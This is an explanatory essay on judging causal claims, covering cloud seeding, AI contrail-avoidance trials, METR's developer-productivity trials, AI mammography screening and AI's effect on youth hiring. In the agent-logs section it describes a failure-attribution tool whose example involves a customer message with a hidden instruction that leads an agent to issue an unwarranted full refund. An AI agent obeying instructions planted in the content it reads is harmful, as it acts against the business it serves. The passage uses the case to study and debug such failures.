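Rainmaker's own research team did the analysis, and the company had money at stake. Four weeks after the report, Rainmaker (2026) announced that it had raised $100 million. Friedrich, whose SNOWIE method the company adapted, told National Geographic that she saw promise in the drones but was sceptical of the published numbers. She also worried that cloud seeding “is being oversold because we have a water crisis”. Her opinion is well informed, but checking the numbers would still require an outside team to repeat the analysis from the radar data.

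Earlier in 2026 the company had made a larger claim, according to KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results*. It reported 82 “unambiguous” signatures and 143 million gallons of water (about 440 acre-feet) in Utah and Oregon, and said this was probably only a small fraction of what it had produced that season. That may be true, but it assumes that many flights without a clear signature also worked, and the signatures can't show that.

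Rainmaker's *Research Report* describes another kind of trace, at least seven holes that opened in clouds over Oregon after drones seeded them. Such holes can be good evidence that ice formed, but they don't show how much water reached the ground.

### The Texas flood

Physical reasoning is most useful when someone claims an effect far too large for the intervention to have caused. In July 2025, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, many of them along the Guadalupe River in Kerr County. People online blamed the company Rainmaker, which had seeded two clouds in the region on 2 July, two days before the river flooded.

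The timing and location make this implausible. Rainmaker's founder, Augustus Doricko, said that the two clouds had dissipated by late afternoon on 2 July, more than a day before the storm that caused the flood developed. The flight was also more than 100 miles from the worst flooding. Doricko had an interest in denying responsibility, but outsiders can check his account of the clouds against public weather radar. This defence is stronger than the one Langmuir's team gave for the 1947 hurricane, which they had seeded directly.

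The amount of water is another problem for the claim. A modest version of the event, with 250 mm of rain over 1,000 square kilometres, would involve about 200,000 acre-feet of water, more than 500 times the upper estimate for SNOWIE's most productive case. A summer thunderstorm can hold far more water than a winter cloud in Idaho, so the comparison doesn't set a strict limit. But silver iodide doesn't add water to the air. The huge supply of moisture needed for the flood came from the tropics and included the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry.

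Some silver iodide may have lingered, as it did between experimental days in Colorado. But we don't need a trial to reject the claim that it caused the flood, because anyone making that claim would have to explain how a trace left over from seeding two small clouds could organise a storm of that size a day later.

The same reasoning can't tell us whether seeding adds 5% to a winter's snow or nothing, because clouds hold enough water for either. It can also set an upper limit on what an AI agent achieved. If an agent controls the heating in buildings that use 10% of a company's gas, and doesn't affect gas use elsewhere, it can't have cut the company's total use by more than 10%. The agent might have cut the total by 1%, but the upper limit doesn't confirm that.

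### What an agent's logs can show

The first claim is usually easy to check for an AI agent, because software can record every message and command. An invoice agent's log can show that it sent a reminder, and a delivery receipt can show that the message reached the customer's mail server. If the customer then pays through a link in the reminder, the agent's owner has a trace from the action to the outcome.

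A payment made through a reminder's link is weaker evidence of causation than a radar line from cloud seeding on a day without natural snow. The link shows how the money arrived, but many customers who click it would have paid without a reminder.

The cause is clearer in some cases. Suppose the agent discovers that an invoice went to a closed email account and sends it to the right address, and the customer pays an hour later. The reminder almost certainly caused that payment to arrive when it did. But the owner can't use such cases to estimate the total effect of all the reminders, just as a cloud seeder can't use the flights with the clearest results to estimate the total effect of seeding.

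Developers who can rerun the agent's environment can do better than read the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for finding which step caused an agent to fail. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The log shows which step issued the refund, but the agent's mistake was deciding to refund the order, one step earlier.

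The tool keeps every step before the chosen decision unchanged, has the same model make that decision again, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times and compares how often the run still ends badly. It can also replace a message or a tool's result, so a developer could remove the hidden instruction and see whether the refunds stop.

Redrawing one step makes the agent redo all the later decisions. An early, irrelevant step can then seem important only because the agent got another chance at the step that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. This identifies the last chance to rescue the run, which isn't always where it started to go wrong.

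Failures that require two mistakes are harder to attribute to individual steps. In one of Shah's artificial tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. The two reductions, 91 and 70 percentage points, add up to 161, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points.

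Shah solves this with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of fixing a step over the possible combinations of other fixed steps. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to an irrelevant third step, so the sum was close to the correct total of 0.91. Checking the tool against planted answers is good practice, though a real agent's run may be much messier than a three-step test.

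Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and the demonstrations use simulated ones. Replaying an invoice agent against last month's records can show that it would sometimes have reminded a different customer, but not whether that customer would have paid.

An experiment can sometimes be repeated under nearly the same natural conditions. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* describes CLOUDLAB, a Swiss project in which drones repeatedly seed low winter cloud that changes little between flights, while researchers systematically adjust the experiment. This works for a fairly uniform layer of cloud over a few kilometres. A river basin or a town never returns to the same state, so replaying an agent that manages one can test the agent's decisions, but researchers have to model everything that follows.

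## Has an AI system been shown to change the environment?

Cloud seeders try to make ice in clouds, while airlines have begun testing AI forecasts to keep planes from making ice clouds by accident. Water vapour in jet exhaust can freeze into a white trail called a contrail. Most contrails vanish quickly, but in cold, humid air they can spread and last for hours, and at night they trap heat. This air tends to lie in wide, shallow layers, so a plane can often avoid it by flying a couple of thousand feet higher or lower.

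The Jet Zero Taskforce's *A Strategic Framework for UK Contrail Impact Mitigation* counts 18 contrail trials worldwide since 2020. Only a minority of them tried to observe the contrails. Google and American Airlines did so in an early test of 70 flights, which reduced contrails by 54%, according to Ritchie's *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds*. The two companies then ran a much larger randomized trial.

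### How the American Airlines trial worked

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, which covered eastbound flights from the United States to Europe on 28 routes (city pairs) for 17 weeks in early 2025. Every two to three weeks, a random draw assigned each route to treatment or control with equal probability.

Google's model, trained on satellite images of earlier contrails, forecast where new ones would form. A flight entered the trial only if the contrails forecast for its ordinary plan would cause at least as much warming as 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This left 1,232 treatment flights and 1,172 control flights. Unlike in Israel 4, the random assignment came before the eligibility check, but the order matters less here because software applied the same rule to both groups.

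For each treatment flight, the planning software also produced a plan by weighing contrails against fuel and other costs. The dispatcher, who plans the flight and shares responsibility for it with the pilots, could release this plan or an ordinary one. Dispatchers and pilots had no sign that a control flight was in the trial.

After the trial, an automated system detected contrails in weather satellite images and matched them to flights by calculating where the wind would have carried the exhaust. The team had already defined its subgroups, and nobody could adjust an outline to suit a flight, as an analyst could with Rainmaker's hand-drawn radar signatures. The main outcome was the share of each group's flight distance that produced an observable contrail.

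### 11.6% or 62%?

| Treatment flights | Number | Fewer contrails than control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1% to 20.3% |
| Released with an avoidance plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7% to 46.0% |
| Released with an avoidance plan and flown as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1% to 75.3% |

The first row is the intention-to-treat result, which keeps every flight in its assigned group (p = 0.011). The last row is a per-protocol result, and news coverage has often quoted this larger number. PYMNTS's *Google and American Airlines Use AI to Reduce Contrails 62%*, for example, gives the 62% figure as the result of a trial of 2,400 flights, although it covers only 112 of them.

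Those 112 flights were not a random sample. Dispatchers told the team they used the avoidance plans less when busy, as they can be during storms or turbulence. Some plans also required climbs or descents mid-flight, which dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid. If bad weather or large contrail regions discouraged dispatchers from using the plans, the flights that did follow them may have been ones that would have formed fewer contrails anyway.

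The definition of "flown as planned" also favours a good result. A flight qualified only if the forecast contrail warming along its actual path was close to the planned amount, which excluded most flights that strayed into contrail-prone air. Leaving out the 78 flights that were released with an avoidance plan but didn't qualify roughly doubles the apparent benefit. Based on the paper's totals, those flights averaged 277 km of observed contrail each, while the 112 flights that qualified averaged 95 km and the control group averaged 255 km.

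### The trial randomized routes but shuffled flights

Boeing 777s made 74% of the flights in the control group and 50% in the treatment group, and Boeing 787s made the rest. If a separate coin toss had assigned each flight, a gap of more than 6 percentage points would have been very rare. A gap of 24 points could occur because each random draw assigned all of a route's flights to the same group for weeks at a time.

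From week 5 onward, every draw put New York–London in the control group and Philadelphia–Zurich in the treatment group. About 20 routes were in all five of those draws, so one or two would be expected to stay in the same group throughout by chance. But as a result, the trial partly compared different routes with each other.

Sankar and colleagues adjusted for aircraft type and the reduction stayed at 11.6%, so the 777s don't seem to have distorted it. But the groups could also have differed in route and weather, which the adjustment didn't cover.

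The p-value has a related problem. Sankar and colleagues calculated it with a randomization test that shuffled the treatment labels among individual flights of the same aircraft type, but the real draw had assigned whole routes. In their own test, the Israel 4 analysts followed the procedure of their actual draw, including the mistakes with the envelopes.

Flights on one route in the same few weeks share some of the same weather, so they aren't fully independent. The team made 130 route assignments from week 5 onward, and each assignment in the trial covered about 15 eligible flights. If the outcomes of flights that share an assignment have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the result is larger than the flight-by-flight test assumes by a factor of about

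1 + (15 − 1)ρ

A correlation of only about 0.07 would raise the p-value from 0.011 to 0.05. The true correlation could be lower, because the weather changes a lot in two or three weeks. The team could easily settle the question by repeating the test with whole routes shuffled.

### Why did the treated flights burn less fuel?

Fuel use is another check for bias. Avoiding contrails usually means flying a less efficient path, and earlier studies estimated that it would raise fuel use by 0.1% to 0.2% across an airline's flights. But the treatment group burned 7.2% less fuel per kilometre than the control group. Most of that difference came from the mix of aircraft. After adjustment, the treatment group still burned 0.55% less (p = 0.044).

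Contrail avoidance shouldn't save fuel, so Sankar and colleagues attribute the saving to remaining differences between the groups, such as routes, weather, or passenger and cargo loads. The saving could also be noise, if shuffling individual flights made this p-value too low as well. Either explanation weakens the contrail result, which comes from the same groups and the same kind of test. But the fuel figures don't measure how large any bias in the contrail result is.

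The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in fuel use. That is true of the 190 flights released with an avoidance plan and of the 112 flown as planned, but not of the full treatment group.

### Seven points from flights that nobody rerouted

If the avoidance plans caused the whole reduction, the 190 flights released with them should account for it. A rough calculation, which Sankar and colleagues did not publish, suggests otherwise. Those flights made up 15.4% of the treatment group and had a 29.5% lower contrail rate than the control group, so they contribute

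0.154 × 29.5 ≈ 4.5 percentage points

of the 11.6. The other 7 points come from 1,042 flights that dispatchers released with ordinary plans. To produce that much of the reduction, their contrail rate must have been about 8% below the control group's, even though they had no avoidance plan. The paper's totals, which don't adjust for aircraft type, give a similar picture, with an average of 239 km of contrail on these flights and 255 km on control flights.

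Chance could easily explain the 8% difference. Judging by the width of the published interval, it is less than two standard errors from zero, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the experiment randomized whole routes. The treated routes may also have crossed air less prone to contrails during the weeks they were treated.

A third explanation, more favourable to the AI, is that dispatchers may have used the plans mostly on flights that would otherwise have produced unusually many contrails. The plans would then have prevented more contrails on the 190 flights than a comparison with the average control flight suggests. But this would account for all 11.6 points only if those flights would have had a contrail rate about 46% above the control group's without the plans, and the plans halved it.

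The software marked eligible treatment flights with a coloured border, which might also have led dispatchers to avoid some contrails without using the avoidance plans. That would be an effect of the trial, but not of the plans.

### Comparing flights with plans they did not use

Sankar and colleagues made a second comparison that helps distinguish between these explanations. For each flight released with an avoidance plan, the software had also produced ordinary plans. The team compared the contrail distance forecast for the cheapest ordinary plan with the distance forecast for the path the plane actually flew.

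| Flights | Compared with control flights, by satellite | Compared with their own unused plans, by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Released with an avoidance plan | 29.5% fewer contrails | 25.0% fewer |
| Flown as planned | 62.0% fewer | 49.2% fewer |

This comparison is between two plans for the same flight, with the same route, aircraft, night and dispatcher, so the dispatcher's choice of flights can't create a difference between them. The 49% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of following a plan than the 62%, although the intervals overlap. If the 49% is right, the 112 flights would have had about a quarter fewer contrails than the control group even without the plans.

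This estimate also counts against the idea that dispatchers picked high-risk flights. If the plans reduced contrails by 25% on the 190 flights, those flights would have had a contrail rate about 6% below the control group's without the plans, not 46% above it. By this estimate, rerouting cut contrails across the whole treatment group by only about 4%. Chance and differences between routes are then the most likely sources of most of the remaining reduction.

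In the journal's public review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), one referee pointed out that route and weather could affect contrails as well as fuel. The authors replied that they had compared each flight with its own unused plan for this reason, and that any bias appeared to be small. This is a good defence of the result for flights that followed a plan, but not of the 11.6%, because most of the flights behind that figure never had an avoidance plan released.

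The comparison depends on the forecast, since no satellite can observe a contrail on a path that nobody flew. The planning software also chose the avoidance route partly because its forecast was low, which tends to favour forecasts that are mistakenly low. However, the average forecast agreed with the satellite observations in every group, including the 112 flights flown as planned.

A blind spot in the satellite system would be harder to notice, because versions of the same matching system produced the forecast's training data and measured the trial's outcome. If the system tends to miss contrails above thick cloud, the forecast would predict few contrails there and planes would be routed there. The system would then miss the new contrails and record a reduction. Nobody has shown that this happened, but checking a sample of flights with ground cameras or another satellite would help rule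 it out.

Even so, there is good evidence that planes following the AI-based plans produced far fewer observable contrails, perhaps half as many. The evidence for an 11.6% reduction across all treated flights is much weaker.

The effect on warming is even less certain, because the satellite measured the length of contrails, not the heat they trapped. The first version of the paper estimated warming from averages for the season, time of day and latitude. Another referee objected that the actual weather on the day matters more. The revised paper added an estimate based on simulations of each observed contrail. The change of model raised the estimated reduction in warming for the 112 flights from 69% to 83%.

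### Cathay Pacific's 40%

In September 2026, Google announced results from a trial with Cathay Pacific. *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* (Armada and Vogler, 2026) reports that more than 80 flights followed routes meant to avoid contrails and reduced the warming from their contrails by roughly 40%. The announcement describes no control group. According to The Next Web's *Cathay Pacific and Google partner on AI contrail avoidance for ultra-long-haul flights*, the 40% is relative to the contrails the same flights would otherwise have made, based on Google's own satellite analysis.

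The baseline is therefore an estimate of contrails that never formed. Its similarity to the comparison with unused plans in the American Airlines trial makes the 40% figure plausible, but this trial has no randomized group to check it against. The figure also covers only flights that followed the avoidance routes, although the trial had targeted more than 100 flights. Over half of the benefit came from Hong Kong–Singapore, a flight of about four hours, so the trial provides less evidence about the ultra-long-haul routes that Google and Cathay emphasised.

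*Towards climate compatible aviation* reports a 70% reduction in contrail effects on 25 TUIfly flights, but the figure comes from a simulation. The planes burned 2.8% more fuel on average.

### Changing a whole airspace

Air traffic controllers can direct every airline's planes, so they can test contrail avoidance without relying on one airline's dispatchers. In 2021 the control centre in Maastricht ran such a test over parts of north-western Europe, using ordinary weather forecasts instead of AI. Controllers moved planes up or down by as much as 2,000 feet, but only on alternate days. *Can we successfully avoid persistent contrails by small altitude adjustments of flights* (Sausen, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trial succeeded at the 97.5% significance level.

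Alternating days is a reasonable substitute for a random draw, because the weather should not depend on whether the date is odd or even. But the trial had far fewer independent units than the 11,340 independent cases that Ehrmanntraut, Sitova and colleagues describe in *Operational Live-Trial for Contrail Prevention at the Maastricht Upper Area Control*. Those cases came from 11 sectors at four times on each of 264 days, but neighbouring sectors share weather and the trial alternated only by day. Controllers also logged altitude changes for only 212 planes.

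Operation Blue Skies, a British project led by Google, will try this with AI forecasts over the eastern North Atlantic in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. Contrails.org's *Operation Blue Skies* describes a plan for about 20 to 40 test days each winter. Around 10,000 flights will pass through the airspace during each winter's test hours, and controllers will move 1% to 5% of them. Google's Paul Hodgson told Fortune (2026) that this would be enough to show a significant reduction across the airspace.

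The design addresses several weaknesses of the American Airlines trial. Controllers will order the changes whenever safe and practical, so the result will depend less on volunteers. GreenAir News reports that crews won't be told why they are changing altitude, and that the organisers avoided partnering with an airline because that could cause bias. Researchers can also measure contrails over the whole region, which would show whether moving some planes causes others to make more contrails.

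Imperial College London's *World’s first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation’s climate* describes the role of its researchers and the University of Cambridge as independent assessment. This is better than a company evaluating itself, but the assessment is not fully separate from the work being assessed. Marc Stettler, who leads Imperial's part, also co-wrote the American Airlines paper and lists an affiliation with Contrails.org, which is helping to design the new trial. Google will forecast the contrails and also use satellite images to track the results.

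The number of flights may also make the trial seem more precise than it is. If researchers compare the whole airspace on different days, the experimental unit is a day. Suppose they have 60 test days and 60 comparison days, and the amount of contrail still varies by 50% from day to day after they adjust for the forecast. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 20%, but would probably miss a reduction of 5%. Moving a few per cent of flights could achieve a 20% reduction, because a small minority of flights cause most contrail warming.

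The launch announcements do not specify how the organisers will choose the comparison days. If they pick days with a lot of contrail-prone air for testing and compare them with the remaining days, the test days will tend to have more contrails anyway, which could hide a real benefit. They could avoid this by choosing the test days at random from days with a suitable forecast, as in Israel 4.

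## What goes wrong when the outcome depends on people?

When an outcome depends on people, they can react to the experiment. In the American Airlines trial, dispatchers could ignore the AI's plans, but the air that formed the contrails could not react to being studied. People know whether they have an AI, and they may refuse to take part, hold back some of their work, give up if they are assigned to the group they didn't want, or tell someone in the other group what they have learned. Two trials with software developers had most of these problems.

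### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran its first trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

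The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would typically have believed that it saved half an hour, while the trial suggests that it added 19 minutes. A survey of these developers would therefore have got the sign of the effect wrong. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

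The forecasts were more useful as a control variate, because the developers made them before the coin toss. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

The developers also reported their own hours and knew which tasks allowed AI. But they believed AI was helping, so any bias in their reports would probably have made AI look better. Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to check whether the developers followed the rules, and found 3 cases of cheating in 54 recordings and no use of AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it. The 19% is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it measures the effect of permission to use AI.

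The result also applies to an unusual group of developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI could have sped up beginners, or people working on unfamiliar code, at the same time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports these results:

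| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The average of the two later estimates, weighted by their precision, is about 6% less time, with an interval from 17% less to 5% more. But METR considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

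Some people refused to join the experiment. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Both kinds of selection happen before the coin toss, so the comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain, but those are the tasks on which AI helps least.

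Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI reduces 80 of them to 95 minutes and the other 20 to 40 minutes, an average saving of 16%. If the developer keeps those 20 out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

Tasks that developers abandon after the coin toss are a more serious problem, because the two groups are then no longer alike. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose each group has ten tasks. Eight take an hour with or without AI, and the other two take six hours without it and three hours with it. The averages are 2 hours without AI and 1.4 hours with it, a saving of 30%. If the developers abandon the two long tasks in the group without AI, its average drops to 1 hour, and AI appears to make tasks take 40% longer. Adjusting for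 forecast difficulty could remove this false slowdown, but the analyst would then find no saving, because the group without AI has no finished long tasks to compare. Intention to treat doesn't solve this either, since an unfinished task has no completion time.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI and so worsened the selection bias.

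Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. If an agent takes 40 minutes and the developer spends another 20 checking its work, the task might be recorded as 60 minutes or 20. Some developers wrote different amounts of documentation and testing code with AI than without, so tasks that took the same time didn't always involve the same amount of work.

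METR thinks selection bias makes AI look less useful than it is, but nobody knows by how much. Even with that bias, the estimate changed from developers taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less. If the two estimates were independent, a change that large would occur by chance only about 2 times in 100. Better tools are the most likely reason, though the ten developers who returned may have differed from the original 16, and developers had also had more practice with AI.

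Recent trials of this kind are also hard to interpret because participants may have lost the habit of working without AI. One developer compared going back to the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial with such people would measure the effect of taking AI away, which may be larger than the original gain from having it.

### Which redesign would work best?

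METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. This addresses the main reason for refusal and is affordable. At the original rate, 250 two-hour tasks would cost $75,000, while the Wyoming seeding project cost $14 million. But how people work over a few intensive days may not resemble how they ordinarily work.

METR could also give every developer the same fixed task. Developers could then no longer withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but the result would depend heavily on which task METR chose. Becker and colleagues criticised an earlier experiment for asking developers to build a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data.

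Another proposal is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to withhold tasks, but METR expects more of them to refuse to take part, since half would have to give up AI completely. The trial would also be less precise, because it could no longer compare the same developer's work with and without AI.

METR's other ideas avoid the refusals but don't replace a trial. Records of who uses AI bring back confounding, because developers choose when to use it. Questionnaires depend on developers' own judgements, which were so wrong in 2025. Tests of agents working alone can show what they can do, but not how much they help a person.

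The most promising option may be for METR to pay developers more and require them to work without AI on only a fifth of their tasks, since they objected to doing so for half. As with leaving only a fifth of suitable clouds unseeded, this would require about 56% more cases than an even split. To limit how many tasks developers withhold, METR could take the next tasks in order from a project's public list instead of asking developers to choose.

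### A trial in which nobody had to give anything up

A much larger trial in Sweden avoided most of these problems. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested AI as an aid to radiologists screening X-ray images for breast cancer. They randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI group and 52,872 to the standard group. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

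| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031, according to epocrates, a medical reference service). Specificity was equal, so AI didn't achieve this by raising more false alarms.

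The result for interval cancers is less clear. Gommers and colleagues define these as cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a 12% reduction. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cases to about 19% more. AI passed the trial's non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Showing that AI reduces interval cancers would take a trial of about 1.2 million women if the true reduction is 12%.

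The increase in cancers found at screening was also much larger than the drop in interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the 76 extra cancers would all have caused symptoms within two years, it should have had about 76 fewer. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, or never. Finding a cancer several years early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused illness leads to needless treatment. The two results don't show how often each happened.

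Still, the comparison between the groups is sound, mainly because the women in the standard group got the care they would have had anyway, so unlike METR's developers, they had no reason to refuse. They also couldn't choose which scans to submit, and a woman's beliefs about AI don't affect whether she has a tumour. Only 19 of the 105,934 women randomized were missing from the analysis.

The trial's timing also helped, because it enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, when reading scans without AI was normal. If AI-supported reading becomes the standard, researchers may find it much harder to persuade women or radiologists to go without it in a later trial. METR's experience suggests that a trial should start before people come to depend on the system.

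### When one person's AI changes another person's result

Even if everyone cooperates, the groups can affect each other. This is called spillover. In cloud seeding, for example, silver iodide can drift into a control area. Among people, spillover can make an effect look smaller or larger than it is.

An AI tool's effect looks smaller when its benefits carry over to work done without it. If the tool teaches a developer how part of a project works, the developer may finish the next task faster without AI, which narrows the gap between completion times with and without the tool.

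Competition makes an AI's effect look larger than it is. Suppose 200 people in a town apply for 100 jobs, and an AI helps some of them write better applications. Those applicants may get jobs that others would have gotten, but the number of jobs stays the same.

| Who gets the AI | AI users hired | Others hired | All applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 50% |
| A random half | 60% | 40% | 50% |
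| Everybody | 50% | – | 50% |

A trial within the town would correctly find that AI users are 20 percentage points more likely to get a job. But they would be taking those jobs from people without the AI, so giving it to everybody would create no jobs. An invoice agent could have the same effect if customers with little cash paid the invoices it chased and delayed paying the rest.

One solution is to randomize whole groups, such as towns, so that people who affect one another are in the same condition. Researchers can also vary the share of people treated from town to town. In the example, people without AI do worse in a half-treated town than in an untreated one (40% against 50%), and this difference directly measures the spillover.

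The drawback is that people in a group tend to have similar outcomes, so the formula for the contrail routes applies here too. With 100 offices of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05 within each office, 5,000 people provide as much information as about 1,450 independent people. If the same 5,000 people work in 20 offices of 250, that number falls to about 370. Recruiting more groups is therefore usually better than enlarging existing ones.

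If there is only one group, such as a single online marketplace, researchers can switch the AI on and off for the whole group in randomly chosen periods. The Maastricht contrail trial did something similar by alternating days. Switching works well when effects appear and fade quickly, but people, unlike clouds, can plan around a schedule.

Suppose a developer gets eight one-hour tasks every week, plus one that takes ten hours without AI and five with it. If the developer does the tasks as they arrive, a week's work takes 18 hours without AI and 13 with it. If the developer saves the long tasks for the AI weeks, the totals become 8 hours without AI and 18 with it, and AI appears to add ten hours. Announcing each week's condition only when the week begins would make this harder, but the developer could still postpone a long task and hope for AI next week. Lasting effects, such as new skills,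 can also carry over from one period to the next. Longer periods reduce both problems but leave fewer periods to compare.

### Has AI reduced hiring of young workers?

Nobody can randomly assign AI to half of an economy, so economists compare young people's employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with their employment in occupations where it can do fewer. The second group serves as the control area.

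Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use US payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The double ratio is

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people losing or leaving jobs. The paper describes it as an early indicator and does not claim that AI caused it.

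Iscenko and Millet (2026) called AI a flawed explanation for an earlier version of these figures. One rival explanation is the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the estimate hardly changed. Their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office jobs.

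The two groups of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones, then lost that lead by late 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the exposed occupations then fell about 17 points behind.

Education is a more serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is better if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the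 least exposed occupations, so few occupations with different exposure have similar shares of graduates.

Experienced workers show no similar gap, which counts against anything that harmed exposed occupations as a whole. But a general slowdown in hiring would still hurt young people most, because they need someone to hire them. How people use AI provides more direct evidence. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of the AI model Claude tend to have it do a task for them, and not where they mainly use it to assist their own work, a pattern that interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

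The gap may also overstate job losses because of spillover. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers were in the more exposed occupations. If AI led five of those 57 to take less exposed jobs instead, employment would fall from 57 to 52 in the more exposed group and rise from 43 to 48 in the less exposed group. The double ratio would then be 0.82, an apparent shortfall of 18%, even though all 100 workers still had jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful increase in workers switching between the groups, but graduates whose first job was a less exposed one would not count as switching.

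Young people may also have found work at companies outside the payroll sample. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national census survey, and the survey's interval included zero. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services, so the 19% may represent some office work fairly well but not the whole economy.

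The French findings are similar in direction. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, report that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations. Contract terminations fell too, which helps explain how companies can hire fewer people without shrinking. Total employment did not differ significantly between companies that use AI intensively and other companies. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and if growing companies adopt it sooner, their growth could hide job losses.

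Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since AI chatbots reached the public, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI. The unexposed jobs serve as a control, like the unseeded area in a cloud seeding experiment. A Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work in law, finance or software, so AI is probably not the main cause.

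That doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 15% in the others, the double ratio would be 0.94, a relative loss of 6% that a headline about the general decline would leave out. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people's chances of getting a job had worsened in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, although its comparison starts in 2019, before ChatGPT.

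The three countries' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The US and French studies tested whether exposed occupations did worse than others, while the main Canadian finding is that hiring fell in both groups. AI has plausibly reduced some entry-level hiring, especially in US office work, but 19% is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

A large company could measure more reliably how an AI system affects its own hiring by randomly choosing which of its offices receive the system first. Even then, it would not know whether the young people it turned away found work elsewhere.

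## What does a learner pick up from rewards based on noisy outcomes?

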